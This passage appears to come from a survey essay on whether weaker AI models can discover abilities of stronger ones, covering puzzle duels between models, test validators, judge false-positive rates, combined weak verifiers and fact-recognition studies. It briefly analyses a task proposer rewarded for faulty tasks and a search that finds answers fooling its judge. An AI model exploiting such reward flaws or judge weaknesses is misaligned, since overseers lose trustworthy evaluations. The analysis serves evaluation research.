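These methods require a model to check a solution instead of solving the problem, and the model can get the checking wrong. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens with test suites for programming problems. Their system first builds a validator, a program that rejects malformed inputs. A model writes 40 example inputs, 10 valid and 30 that break the rules slightly, and then writes three candidate validators. The system keeps the one that classifies the most examples correctly. It uses much the same process to choose the program that compares answers.

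They then tried the tests on 7,538 existing contest problems, using 195,988 solutions submitted by people. The tests rejected 14.1% of the correct solutions and accepted 3.7% of the incorrect ones. Four earlier sets of tests rejected between 25.8% and 46.3% of the correct solutions. On another 720 recent problems, with solutions written by models, both error rates were below 1.5%. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's o3 wrote the first set of tests and GPT-5 wrote the second.

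Even low error rates matter when an ability is rare. Suppose a target solves 5% of a hard kind of problem, and the tests have the error rates of the larger study. About 4.3% of its attempts would be correct and pass, and about 3.5% would be incorrect but still pass, so nearly half of the apparent successes would be false. If a prober reports a surprising ability from a few passes, someone should read the solutions or run them against a second set of tests.

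Wrong tests can also distort how a prober learns. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a proposer writes programming problems with five unit tests each, and a solver's reward is the share of tests it passes. The proposer gets a reward of 1 unless the solver passes all the tests or none, because the paper considers those problems too easy or too difficult. But if one of the five tests is wrong, a perfect solution passes only the other four, and the proposer gets its full reward for a faulty task. The proposer also gets no reward for a problem that the solver solves perfectly, although such problems are needed to show what the solver can do.

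### Eighteen models set each other puzzles

The largest test of models as problem setters is Henniger and Poesia's tournament. It is based on the public duels of Renaissance mathematicians, who won by solving their rival's problems and posing problems their rival couldn't solve. In each round, the proposer writes a Python function that returns true for a correct answer, and provides a sample solution. The opponent sees the function but not the proposer's notes. If the sample solution fails, the opponent wins. Otherwise, the opponent tries the puzzle. The proposer wins if the opponent fails, and the round is a draw if the opponent succeeds.

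The 18 entrants included low-effort settings of two of the models. Every ordered pair played three duels of 14 rounds each, for a total of 918 duels. Each entrant proposed 714 puzzles, for a total of 12,852. The tournament cost about $2,400.

Opponents solved 55.6% of proposals. Another 28.2% had a wrong sample solution, and the remaining 16.3% were valid puzzles that the opponent could not solve. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote such a puzzle in 60.4% of its rounds as proposer, and GPT-5.5, the next best, in 38.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in only 1.8%, although it solved 69.5% of the valid puzzles that others set for it. Its sample solution was wrong just 3.2% of the time, so it failed mainly because its puzzles were too easy.

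The planted solutions often failed because of simple errors in arithmetic or recall. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a small puzzle based on RSA, a widely used encryption method, but made a mistake when raising a number to the fifth power and taking the remainder. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly recalled the theory behind a famous equation of Fermat's and then made a multiplication error. GPT-5.5 wrote a sound puzzle about elliptic curves but misremembered one digit of a 64-digit constant. A prober that could run code before submitting its puzzle would catch all of these errors, so the 28.2% is probably much higher than necessary.

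The amount of reasoning also mattered. At low effort, GPT-5.5 still solved 89.3% of valid puzzles, down from 97.6%, but its rate of wrong sample solutions rose from 9.7% to 66.4%. GPT-4o, which does no extended reasoning, got its sample solution wrong on 74.8% of its proposals. GPT-4o's tasks in Automated Capability Discovery were mostly valid, but there it could revise its drafts and didn't have to make them as hard as possible. A model's ability to write valid tasks evidently depends heavily on the conditions.

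A valid puzzle can also test something other than what its author intended. DeepSeek designed another RSA puzzle to require reasoning about remainders, but GPT-5.5 noticed that the number 1 satisfied the checker. GPT-5.5 set a puzzle that called for a search through more than four billion numbers, but Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it as the first block of the Bitcoin ledger and recalled the answer. Someone who read only the puzzles and the verdicts would credit these solvers with skills they had not used. The checker can also fail a solver that has the ability being tested. Claude Opus 4.8 found the intended solution to one puzzle but lost the round because it put formatting marks around its answer.

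### Puzzles that their authors could not solve again

The score in these duels doesn't measure how well a prober can find abilities it lacks. A proposer wins by writing a puzzle that its opponent can't solve. To find an ability it lacks, a prober has to write a puzzle that the target solves and the prober can't, and the duels count that result as a draw.

Henniger and Poesia do provide the data to find such rounds. After the duels, they gave each model its own valid puzzles again, without its notes, to see whether it could solve them. Together, the results of the duels and this second run divide the valid puzzles as follows.

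| | Author solved it again | Author did not |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent solved it | 6,685 | 456 |
| Opponent did not | 1,611 | about 470 |

Models failed to re-solve about one in ten of the valid puzzles they had written, so a model can write a valid task that it cannot solve on a fresh attempt. GPT-5.4 failed on 115 of its 670, the most of any model. One of its puzzles amounted to factoring a large number that it had built from a known prime, a simple example of a planted solution.

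The opponent solved 456 puzzles that the author did not, about 5% of the valid ones. These puzzles are the most direct evidence available that a model can set another model a task it cannot solve itself. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, which weakens this evidence. If two copies of one model each had a 90% chance of solving every puzzle, the opponent would still solve 9% of them when the author failed. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which would lower this figure, but chance could still account for many of the 456.

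The results for individual authors are more informative. If the opponents were no better than the author at the author's puzzles, then the puzzles that only the opponent solved should not outnumber those that only the author solved. For most models they didn't. With GPT-5.5 as author, only the opponent solved 8 puzzles and only GPT-5.5 solved 254. But GPT-4o, the weakest solver in the tournament, failed to re-solve 18 of its 180 valid puzzles, and its opponents solved all 18. GPT-4o solved only one puzzle that its opponent didn't. If the models were equally able, a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. DeepSeek V3.2 shows the same pattern less strongly, with 50 puzzles that only the opponent solved and 25 that only DeepSeek did.

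So a weak model can write valid puzzles that stronger models reliably solve more often than it does, but it is less clear that this counts as discovering a capability. GPT-4o re-solved 90% of its valid puzzles, while its opponents solved 99%. GPT-4o therefore lacks the ability to solve such puzzles if the threshold θ is 95%, but not if it is 90%. The puzzles were also easy. Three other models later solved 96% of them, compared with 23% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-4o's puzzles mostly showed that other models make fewer mistakes on simple code.

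A better test would give both models many attempts at each of a set of new puzzles, of the same kind as those an author failed to re-solve. Henniger and Poesia's topic tags could help to group the puzzles. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, to assign the tags, and 81% of the 3,607 different tags appeared on five puzzles or fewer.

The puzzles were less varied than you might expect from that number. Almost half involved modular arithmetic (calculation with remainders), and 85% had at least one tag for mathematics, cryptography or self-reference. The format can express any goal that a Python program can check, but the models mostly used a small part of that range. They also favored different topics, so the abilities a duel tested depended on which model was proposing. Gemini 3 Flash used bit manipulation in 80.7% of its puzzles, while GPT-5.5's most common topic was cryptography, at 50.7%.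 Only Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote puzzles in lambda calculus, a minimal formal language for functions, and only GPT-5.5 wrote puzzles about elliptic-curve cryptography.

Henniger and Poesia found that models were not noticeably better at solving puzzles written by models from the same developer, even though such models may share training data or habits. After adjusting for the strength of each proposer and solver, the odds of solving a puzzle were 1.03 times as high when both models came from the same developer, a difference of about half a percentage point that was well within chance (p = 0.87). The test does not show whether related models overlook the same topics, since it covers only puzzles that some model wrote.

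### Ranking stronger models

Gould and colleagues come closest to the situation facing a developer of the strongest model, because they let weaker models set questions for stronger ones. In their game, models take turns writing multiple-choice questions about what a piece of code outputs, along with nine wrong answers per question. Each model answers a question repeatedly, seeing the right answer and a different set of three wrong ones in random order, until the estimate of its success rate is stable. A rating system then ranks the models by how well they answered.

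Four weaker models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5) played first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 then answered the questions they had written. Sonnet 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.5. When these two stronger models later joined the game and set their own questions, the ranking hardly changed.

The study also shows that a setter can write valid tasks without being able to solve them reliably. The prompt told setters to aim for questions that they would answer correctly 60% to 80% of the time, but in the full game with six models, Haiku 3.5 wrote none that it could answer correctly more than 55% of the time. Its questions were still valid because the answers came from running the code. Haiku 3.5 was also better at challenging other models than one would expect from its own answers.

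Still, ranking two stronger models is much easier than discovering what they can do. Suppose a weak model writes a set of questions and gets 70% of them right, while two stronger models get 85% and 95%. With enough questions, the difference between the stronger models is clear. But if θ is 60%, all three models have the capability, so the questions haven't revealed one that the weak model lacks. The stronger models may just make fewer mistakes on a task the weak model can also do.

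A test can also reveal a new ability without changing the ranking. If 2 questions in a set of 200 require an ability that only one of the stronger models has, they raise its total by at most one percentage point, which may not change its rank. An ability that none of the questions test doesn't affect the ranking at all. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that all the setters in a game may share a blind spot. A ranking can be stable and agree with other benchmarks even if every setter consistently misses the same ability.

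Individual questions are more promising than the ranking. On one of them, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were right every time, while the other four models, including the higher-ranked Sonnet 3.5, were almost always wrong. A prober that found such a question could write similar ones and see whether the gap persisted. A persistent gap would be evidence of a specific ability, which the prober would then have to describe.

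### Whether good solvers make good setters

If setting tasks and solving them were the same skill, a weak solver would make a poor prober, whatever methods it used. The available studies seem to disagree about whether they are the same. Henniger and Poesia found a rank correlation of 0.81 between how well models solved puzzles and how often they won as proposers. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) describe the two abilities as "decoupled" in *League of LLMs*.

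In Guo and colleagues' league, eight models took turns setting questions in mathematics and programming. The setter supplied a reference answer, the other seven models answered, and the models then graded each other. In programming, the researchers compared each model's average score on other models' questions with the other models' average score on its questions. OpenAI's o3-mini was the second-best solver, yet its questions were among the easiest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best solver and also set hard questions.

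One reason for the disagreement is the choice of models. The tournament included models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, and a wide range of ability tends to produce a high correlation. Among its eight best solvers, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.33. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, solved more puzzles than Gemini 3.1 Pro but won half as often when proposing them. Eight models are too few to measure a correlation well, in either study, but the figure suggests that the two results are compatible, because very weak models are bad at both tasks and the best solver among strong models need not be the best proposer.

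The two studies also define good problem-setting differently. In the duels, a proposer has to supply a correct sample solution, so its score partly measures its ability to solve. If we count only the valid puzzles and measure how often they stumped the opponent, the correlation is still about 0.72, down from 0.81. The league neither penalized setters for lacking a correct solution nor rewarded them for stumping anyone. It prompted them to write an original and difficult problem with a scoring scheme.

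That scheme covered readability and modularity as well as correctness, so a low average score could mean that a question was hard, or that the answers were correct but untidy. The graders were also models. OpenAI's models gave answers from their own family an average of 79.9 out of 100 and other answers 70.9, though Guo and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect better answers. Each model set only five programming questions, one per run, whereas each entrant in the duels proposed 714 puzzles. Five questions graded this way are a weak basis for calling a model a good or bad setter.

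One of the league's mathematics questions shows how badly a setter can misjudge its own task. Guo and colleagues present it as an example of professional-level question writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each whole number −1 if the sum of its base-3 digits was odd and +1 if the sum was even, then asked for the value at zero of a function built from this sequence. The reference answer takes four steps and leaves the value as an expression containing an infinite sum.

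But all powers of 3 are odd, so the sum of a number's base-3 digits is odd exactly when the number itself is odd. The sequence is therefore −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on, and the function is a standard textbook one whose value at zero is −1/2. The expression in the reference answer has the same value, but a solver who saw the shortcut would appear to contradict it, and the judges would have to work out that the two answers are equal. At least three people had checked every question and reference answer in the study and found no errors. This reference answer was correct, but the task was much easier than its author and readers supposed.

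### Judgement, taste and long projects

A checker can test for an ability if a program can recognise correct results. This covers much of mathematics, programming, logic and games, and some abilities that matter for safety, such as finding an input that makes a program crash. Planting a solution in advance also makes it possible to test detection and recovery, such as finding an error or breaking a code.

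Neither method works well for tasks that depend on taste. Gould and colleagues give "write a moving poem" as an example of a question their framework has to exclude. A prober could plant an answer by taking an admired poem, writing a worse version and asking the target which is better. But this tests whether the target can recognize the better poem, not whether it can write one, and it assumes that the original deserves its reputation. It also works only if the prober can make the poem worse without making the change obvious.

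A prober can test some kinds of judgement by using cases whose results are already known. It can describe a business decision or a scientific prediction, leave out the result, and ask the target what will happen. The prober can then check the answer against the known result without needing good judgement itself. The target must not have read about the events, however. Good decisions can also turn out badly, so the prober would need many cases to distinguish judgement from luck.

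Long projects are harder still. A program can test the software a target delivers after a week's work, but it can't easily check whether another programmer could maintain that software or whether the target built the right thing. Each attempt is also expensive, so the prober gets few results to estimate a success rate from. The prober could divide the project into small tasks and check each one, but the target may pass them all and still be unable to plan the whole project, notice that an early decision was wrong, and correct it.

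## Recognising success at something the prober cannot do

A checking program or a planted answer determines whether the target has succeeded. A prober with neither must judge the target's answer itself. It then relies on the *generator–verifier gap*, the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it tells them from wrong ones. If a model could recognise only the answers it could produce, it would miss every success at a task it could not do.

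Two rates describe how well a judge recognises success. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. P(recognise), the last factor in the chance of a discovery, is a TPR. A judge can raise it to 1 by accepting everything, but then it also accepts every wrong answer, so its acceptance is no evidence that an answer is correct.

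### How rare successes produce false discoveries

If a share p of the target's answers is correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR).

Suppose the prober tests tasks at the edge of what the target can do, and 5% of the target's answers are correct. The judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 40 of the 50 correct ones and 190 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 40 of the 230 accepted answers, about 17%, are correct, so most of the discoveries the prober reports would be false.

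A judge that accepted every correct answer would raise the figure only to 21%. Reducing false positives helps much more. The programming tests in *AutoCode* accepted only 3.7% of wrong solutions, so at the same base rate slightly more than half of the solutions they passed would be correct. For the figure to reach 90%, the judge here would have to accept fewer than one wrong answer in 200. A judge's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR/FPR. Here that ratio is 4, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 4 to 19. If the two rates are equal, the judge's approval carries no information.

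The same judge can look excellent on ordinary questions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compares a judge model's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human ratings. The judge accepted 85% of the answers that people rated correct and 3.2% of those they rated incorrect. Since GPT-4o was right 72% of the time, 98.6% of the accepted answers were correct. If the target were right 5% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, 58% of the accepted answers would be correct.

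Success rates of 5% or less occur in the cases that would interest a developer most. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none. If Astra had submitted one answer to each problem, the judge in the example would have accepted, on average, about 13 wrong answers and one or two right ones.

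*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open, and experts then reviewed the results. The reviewers classed 13 conjectures as addressed. Eight of those already had solutions in the literature, and the other five solutions seemed new. A prober that recognised all 13 solutions as correct could still have misreported eight of them as new mathematics.

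However, a capability is more than one success, so the prober can improve its odds by testing each candidate ability on several tasks. Suppose it has 100 candidates, five of which are real. The target solves 90% of fresh tasks for a real ability and 10% for the others. With the judge from the example, the target would pass 74% of the time on the real ones and 26% on the others. If the prober sets ten fresh tasks for each ability and requires at least seven passes, about 90% of the abilities it reports will be real. This works only if the judge's errors are independent from one task to the next. If the same sort of mistake fools the judge every time, ten tasks provide little more evidence than one.

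### Where checking is easier than doing

A Sudoku is easier to check than to solve because only solving it requires a search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who has a verifier also has a generator, since they can propose candidates until the verifier accepts one. The gap between checking and solving is therefore the amount of work the search takes.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three requirements for a good verifier. Its verdicts must be accurate, checking an answer must take far less effort than producing one, and a generator trained against it must not be able to learn to get false claims approved. The paper argues that such verifiers exist today only for formal domains, in the form of proof checkers, running code and the rules of games. In the Erdős results, every accepted solution was formally verified, so the evaluators could recognise success on problems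 that nobody was known to have solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* adds that the impact on mathematics will depend on experts understanding the solutions, and that this work has only begun. A proof checker can confirm that the target succeeded without showing the prober what skill it used.

The advantage of checking shrinks or disappears for other kinds of task. Confirming the date of an obscure battle takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. In a long argument, the judge may follow every step and still do badly, because small errors add up. If it wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, it will find fault with about 39% of sound 50-step arguments. If it ignores minor doubts, it may miss the one false step that ruins an argument.

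Success is perhaps hardest to recognise in plausible expert prose. A legal opinion can cite the right kinds of authority, weigh the objections and reach a measured conclusion, yet rest on a misread statute. A model judging it without legal knowledge can assess those features but not whether the statute was read correctly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* holds that judging is easier than producing by an especially wide margin in creative work, because a piece has to be both good and new. But it also says that the judge's verdict there is approximate, so using it to choose among answers raises their expected quality without guaranteeing that any one of them is correct.

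Choosing among more answers doesn't remove this limit. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. When the judge picked the best of 4,096 answers, it achieved 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have. The paper also cites Gao and colleagues (2023), who found that when they optimised a model's answers against a fixed learned judge, the judge's scores kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell. A prober that searches thousands of answers for the most impressive one runs a similar risk, since it will tend to find the answers that fool it.

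### The claim that a judge cannot grade what it cannot solve

Some researchers doubt that a model can grade answers to questions it can't answer. They argue that a judge must know the right answer to tell whether an answer is right, and that knowing the right answer means being able to solve the problem.

The first step fails whenever a judge can test an answer directly. Someone who doesn't know how to solve a cubic equation can confirm that 7 is a solution of x³ − 6x² − 5x − 14 = 0 by substituting it. But if the question asks for every real solution, substitution doesn't show that there are no others. Many tasks similarly have one part that is easy to check and another that requires the judge to do the work again.

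The argument does describe how models often judge in practice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that models asked to check a solution tend to work out their own answer and compare the two. As problems got harder, the models made more mistakes in their own answers and so rejected more correct solutions. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. The rest must have had other causes, so an inability to solve the problem only partly explains the wrongful rejections.

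The study used 14 open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o. Each acted as both generator and verifier on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning problems. All had objective answers, which the verifiers did not see. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers defined a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models. Verifiers then judged eight attempts from each set of 64, four correct and four incorrect where possible. They wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

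Verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems (a higher true-positive rate), but their ability to reject wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty.

The generator's strength mainly affected the false-positive rate. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama 3.1 8B but 83% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou, Xu and colleagues explain that weak models make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models miss a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake. Since both Qwen models come from one developer, shared errors may account for part of the 83%, but nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern.

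Both findings apply to a weak prober looking for a strong target's abilities, because it must judge a strong generator's answers to hard problems. It is therefore likely to miss more real successes and accept more false ones. At a false-positive rate of 83%, even a judge that accepted every correct answer would improve the odds very little. If 5% of all answers were correct, about 6% of the accepted ones would be.

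The verifier's own strength also mattered, but how much depended on the problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues scored verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 0.65. On hard knowledge questions it stayed flat, and on hard reasoning problems verifiers did worse than chance.

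Two judges with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 can differ greatly in how useful they are for discovery. Suppose 5% of answers are correct. If one judge accepts 65% of correct answers and 35% of wrong ones, about 9% of the answers it accepts will be correct. If the other accepts only 35% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, 27% of the answers it accepts will be correct. A prober looking for rare abilities should use the stricter judge, even though it will miss most of the successes.

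So the claim is too strong as a general rule. There is a good deal of evidence for a weaker version, that models judge worse on questions they can't answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues cite Krumdick and colleagues (2025), who found that a judge's performance changes significantly depending on whether it can answer the question itself. Zhou and Xu's difficulty measure doesn't test this directly, because it averages over all 15 models, and a strong verifier may well solve a problem that most of the others cannot. The models are also old. When the researchers repeated parts of the study with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, difficulty still affected how well verifiers accepted correct answers, and generator strength still affected how well they caught mistakes. But longer reasoning helped overall and changed how well verifiers rejected wrong answers.

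### What a reference answer changes

A judge that has the correct answer does not need to solve the problem itself. For mathematics, the grading prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) instructs the judge to decide only whether two final results agree, to ignore errors in the working, and not to verify the answer for itself.

Reference material also helps people judge answers. *Beyond Case Law* argues that rating GPT-4o's legal answers didn't require legal expertise, because the two raters, both authors of the paper, had the official answer and the relevant legal documents beside them. The raters agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

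Models don't always follow the reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an ideal judge as one that marks answers by the given reference, and studies failures that arise from the judge's own knowledge. References can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a study of open-ended questions, notes that judges without a reference tend to credit wrong answers, while judges that have only a reference reject correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges doesn't correct for these omissions, because they all use the same incomplete reference.

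*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging an answer from listing every acceptable answer in advance. Listing is a generation task, so a prober that writes its own list may leave out answers it would recognise as good. If the target knows more than the prober, the missing answers are likely to include those that would have revealed the target's ability.

Planted solutions and records can supply a reference that the prober couldn't have worked out, but only for some kinds of task.

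### Combining weak judges

Several unreliable judges might do better than one. Suppose three judges each have the error rates from the first example, and the prober accepts an answer only if all three do. If their errors are independent, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 17% to 77%, but the prober accepts only about half of the correct answers. If the judges always make the same errors, the share stays at 17%.

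Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 models that either judge answers or score them. They measure the gap differently. A model answers each question K times, a verifier picks one answer, and the gap is

Pass@K − success rate,

where Pass@K is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the K, and the success rate is the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. In the sense used so far, a large gap is good news for a prober, since the model judges better than it produces. In this sense, a large gap means that the verifier is overlooking correct answers.

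Their method, Weaver, turns each verifier's score into a yes or no and discards the least useful verifiers. It estimates how accurate the others are from how often they agree. To see why this can work, suppose half of the answers are correct. Two verifiers that each accept half of the answers at random will both accept about 25% of them. Two verifiers that independently accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones also each accept half of the answers, but they will both accept about 34% of them. With enough verifiers, Weaver can estimate each one's error rates from such patterns and give more weight to the more accurate ones. It needs the correct answers for only 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often the generator is right.

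In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times. The table shows the share of questions for which each method picked a correct answer. The average covers four question sets. The hardest was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
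| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier (Pass@100) | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Choosing the most common answer left an average gap of 19.7 percentage points, and Weaver reduced it to 4.2. Weaver's average was also one point higher than that of OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model that answered each question once. In a smaller version, Llama 3.1 8B answered the questions and no verifier had more than 8 billion parameters. Choosing the most common answer gave 57.2%, and Weaver gave 70.0%.

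This is good evidence that weak judges together provide more information than any one of them does alone. But the task was to choose the best of 100 answers, and a method that always chooses one will do so even when all 100 are wrong, as they were for 19% of the questions on GPQA Diamond. A prober has to decide whether the target succeeded at all. Weaver estimates the probability that each answer is correct, so a prober could set a threshold, but the success rates in the table don't show how well that would work.

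The verifiers were also about as large as the generator or smaller, and the generator was not especially strong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the same verifiers would be less reliable with a stronger target. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver had trouble on a very difficult mathematics set because so few of the answers were correct. They also found that adding verifiers brought diminishing returns, which they attribute to correlated biases on hard examples. Weaver's estimates assume that judges err independently, given whether the answer is correct. When this assumption is false, agreement among judges looks like accuracy. A prober cannot easily check the assumption, because it lacks the correct answers for the tasks where the check matters most.

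### Recognising facts that a model cannot recall

A person who can't remember a film's name may still recognise the name immediately. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) ask when language models have this kind of gap between producing an answer and recognising one. They distinguish gaps in factual knowledge from gaps in computation, where finding a solution takes more work than checking it, and gaps in aesthetic judgement, where nobody can measure the result objectively.

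The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, to control what the models had seen, and wrote ten sentences expressing each fact. They trained models from four families, at two sizes each, on these sentences, then tested whether a model could supply the fact, accept a correct statement of it, and reject an incorrect one. All the models learned to verify facts before they could produce them. With more training, their ability to produce the facts usually caught up. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented ones but remained fairly good at recognising them.

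The researchers looked for the same pattern in larger models, using stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They expected the models to have seen stock prices most often and lottery numbers least. For facts with very little coverage, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. With somewhat more coverage, they could verify it but not reliably produce it, and with even more they could do both. The models did not fully reach this last stage for lottery numbers in any year.

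A prober can therefore recognise some facts that it can't recall, but only those it has partly learned. If the target states a fact that the prober saw almost nothing about in training, the prober can't confirm it, just as it couldn't have supplied it.

For facts in the middle range, the gap can be quite large. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine that two people disagree about a score, one of them is right, and each asks the model to check their version. If the two verdicts are independent, 70% of the time the model will support only the person who is right, and 2.4% of the time it will support only the other person. A prober like this could show that a target recalls such scores more reliably than the prober does. But if only 5% of the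 target's answers were correct, just 26% of the answers the prober accepted would be correct.

Davidson and colleagues take account of this problem in their measure of verification. They subtract the score that a model would get by always giving the more common verdict. If 95% of the statements are wrong, a judge that is right 80% of the time scores −0.15, because it would do better to reject everything. (This wouldn't discover anything, of course, so the measure is a test of whether a judge adds information and not a guide to how a prober should behave.)

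The choice of wrong answers also matters. A model that rejects "Banana" as the capital of France has shown less knowledge than one that rejects "London". The researchers asked models whether a song had held a particular place in the Billboard Hot 100, the American singles chart, in a given week. The models were less likely to reject songs that had held that place in a nearby week than other songs from the top ten. After the researchers trained models to replace one invented fact with another, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted the old one. A stronger target's mistakes will probably include many near misses and outdated facts, the kinds of wrong answer these models tended to accept.

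Smaller models in the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families lost more of their ability to reject incorrect statements than of their ability to accept correct ones. A developer who uses a small model as a prober to save money is therefore likely to get more false positives, which do the most harm when successes are rare. More reasoning did little to improve overall verification in either family, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. This may be because a model that thinks longer about a half-remembered fact, such as a basketball score, just finds more reasons to believe it.

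### Telling which model is stronger from answers that are all correct

A judge may be able to recognise a strong model without being able to tell whether its answers are correct. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions, tested this with transcripts of tasks that the models had already solved. An answer key had settled which answers were correct, so the judge could judge each model only by how it reached its answer.

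The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each half-year, they used the previous half-year's models as references and treated a question as saturated if the three strongest references had all answered it correctly. The judge, one of those three, was given two correct transcripts for a saturated question and had to choose which came from the more capable model. It was shown each pair in both orders. The researchers used comparisons between references to measure how often the judge preferred the stronger model, then converted its preferences about new models into estimates of their capability. They checked the estimates against the new models' results on harder questions the judge never saw.

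Across 16 new models and four subjects, the estimates from judging transcripts in pairs had a mean squared error of 0.26. The error was 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the references, 1.01 when the judge rated single transcripts from 1 to 10, and 0.86 for a method based on countable features such as length. Judging in pairs was clearly better than the baseline in coding and cybersecurity, but the improvements in science and mathematics could have been due to chance. The baseline is rather easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. The study doesn't report how much of the advantage would remain over a baseline that extends the past trend.

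The judge was often weaker than the models it was judging. In cybersecurity in early 2026, the judge was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, with an estimated capability of 1.01. The estimates for the eight new models ranged from 1.11 to 2.12, though given the uncertainty, the weakest may not have been stronger than the judge. The error was 0.20, compared with 1.70 for the baseline. More generally, the error did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the strongest reference.

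The study offers less evidence on whether a much weaker judge could do the same. Using the second- or third-strongest reference as the judge made little difference, but these were still among the best models of their half-year. When the researchers used older models as both references and judges, the error for the science questions of early 2026 rose from 0.25 with models from late 2025 to 0.47 with models from early 2025, and to 10.39 with models from 2023. The judges' weakness may not be the main reason, since the error also grew when the models being evaluated were older than the references. The judges seem to do best on models that resemble the ones they were calibrated on.

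In early 2025, judges from before the era of reasoning models underestimated the mathematical capability of five reasoning models by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three conventional ones. Hiding the reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to 3.37. A prober that relied on this method would have missed a major advance.

In mathematics in early 2026, the estimates got worse as the judge saw more questions, which suggests that it was repeating a bias. Combining the three candidate judges was usually no better than using one. The method also worked less well when the researchers used only questions that every model could solve, with a pooled error about half of the baseline's, compared with a fifth in the main experiment.

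A judge may identify the stronger model because it sees a derivation, without establishing that the derivation is sound. In one example, two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a quantum system. GPT-OSS-20B mostly relied on a standard result, while GLM-5.2, the more capable model, derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 whichever answer came first, and praised its rigour. But it didn't notice that the derivation gave the sum of the squares of two eigenvalues as 1, when it is 2.

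This kind of judgement could still help a prober decide where to look. If a target's work on one type of task consistently seems better than the prober's own, the prober can set harder tasks of that type and look for ones whose answers a program or an expert can check. The comparison gives the prober a reason to suspect an ability, but isn't enough to identify it. A target that solves problems in an unfamiliar way may also not look impressive to the prober.

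## What a weaker examiner can and cannot establish in theory

The judges in these studies made errors that a better model might have avoided, but other limits apply to every judge, whatever its error rate. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, derives several of these limits from the idea that a judge can't base a verdict on a difference it doesn't perceive. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its proofs are short and easy to check. It is harder to tell how well its definitions fit language models.

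Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied *interactive proofs*, in which a weak computer confirms claims it could not have worked out itself by sending random questions to a powerful one. This older theory is compatible with the previous one, although the two seem to conflict. Together they explain why it is much easier to show that a target has an ability than to show that it lacks one.

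### What a partition is

Mahran describes an agent by its *partition*, which sorts all possible inputs into classes. Two inputs are in the same class if the agent can't tell them apart. One partition is at least as fine as another if it makes every distinction the other makes. Two partitions are incomparable if each makes a distinction that the other doesn't. Mahran expects this to be usual for agents built in different ways.

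Mahran assumes that an agent's reply depends only on what the agent perceives of the input. A judge must therefore give the same verdict to two answers that look the same to it. If one should pass and the other should fail, the judge gets one of them wrong.

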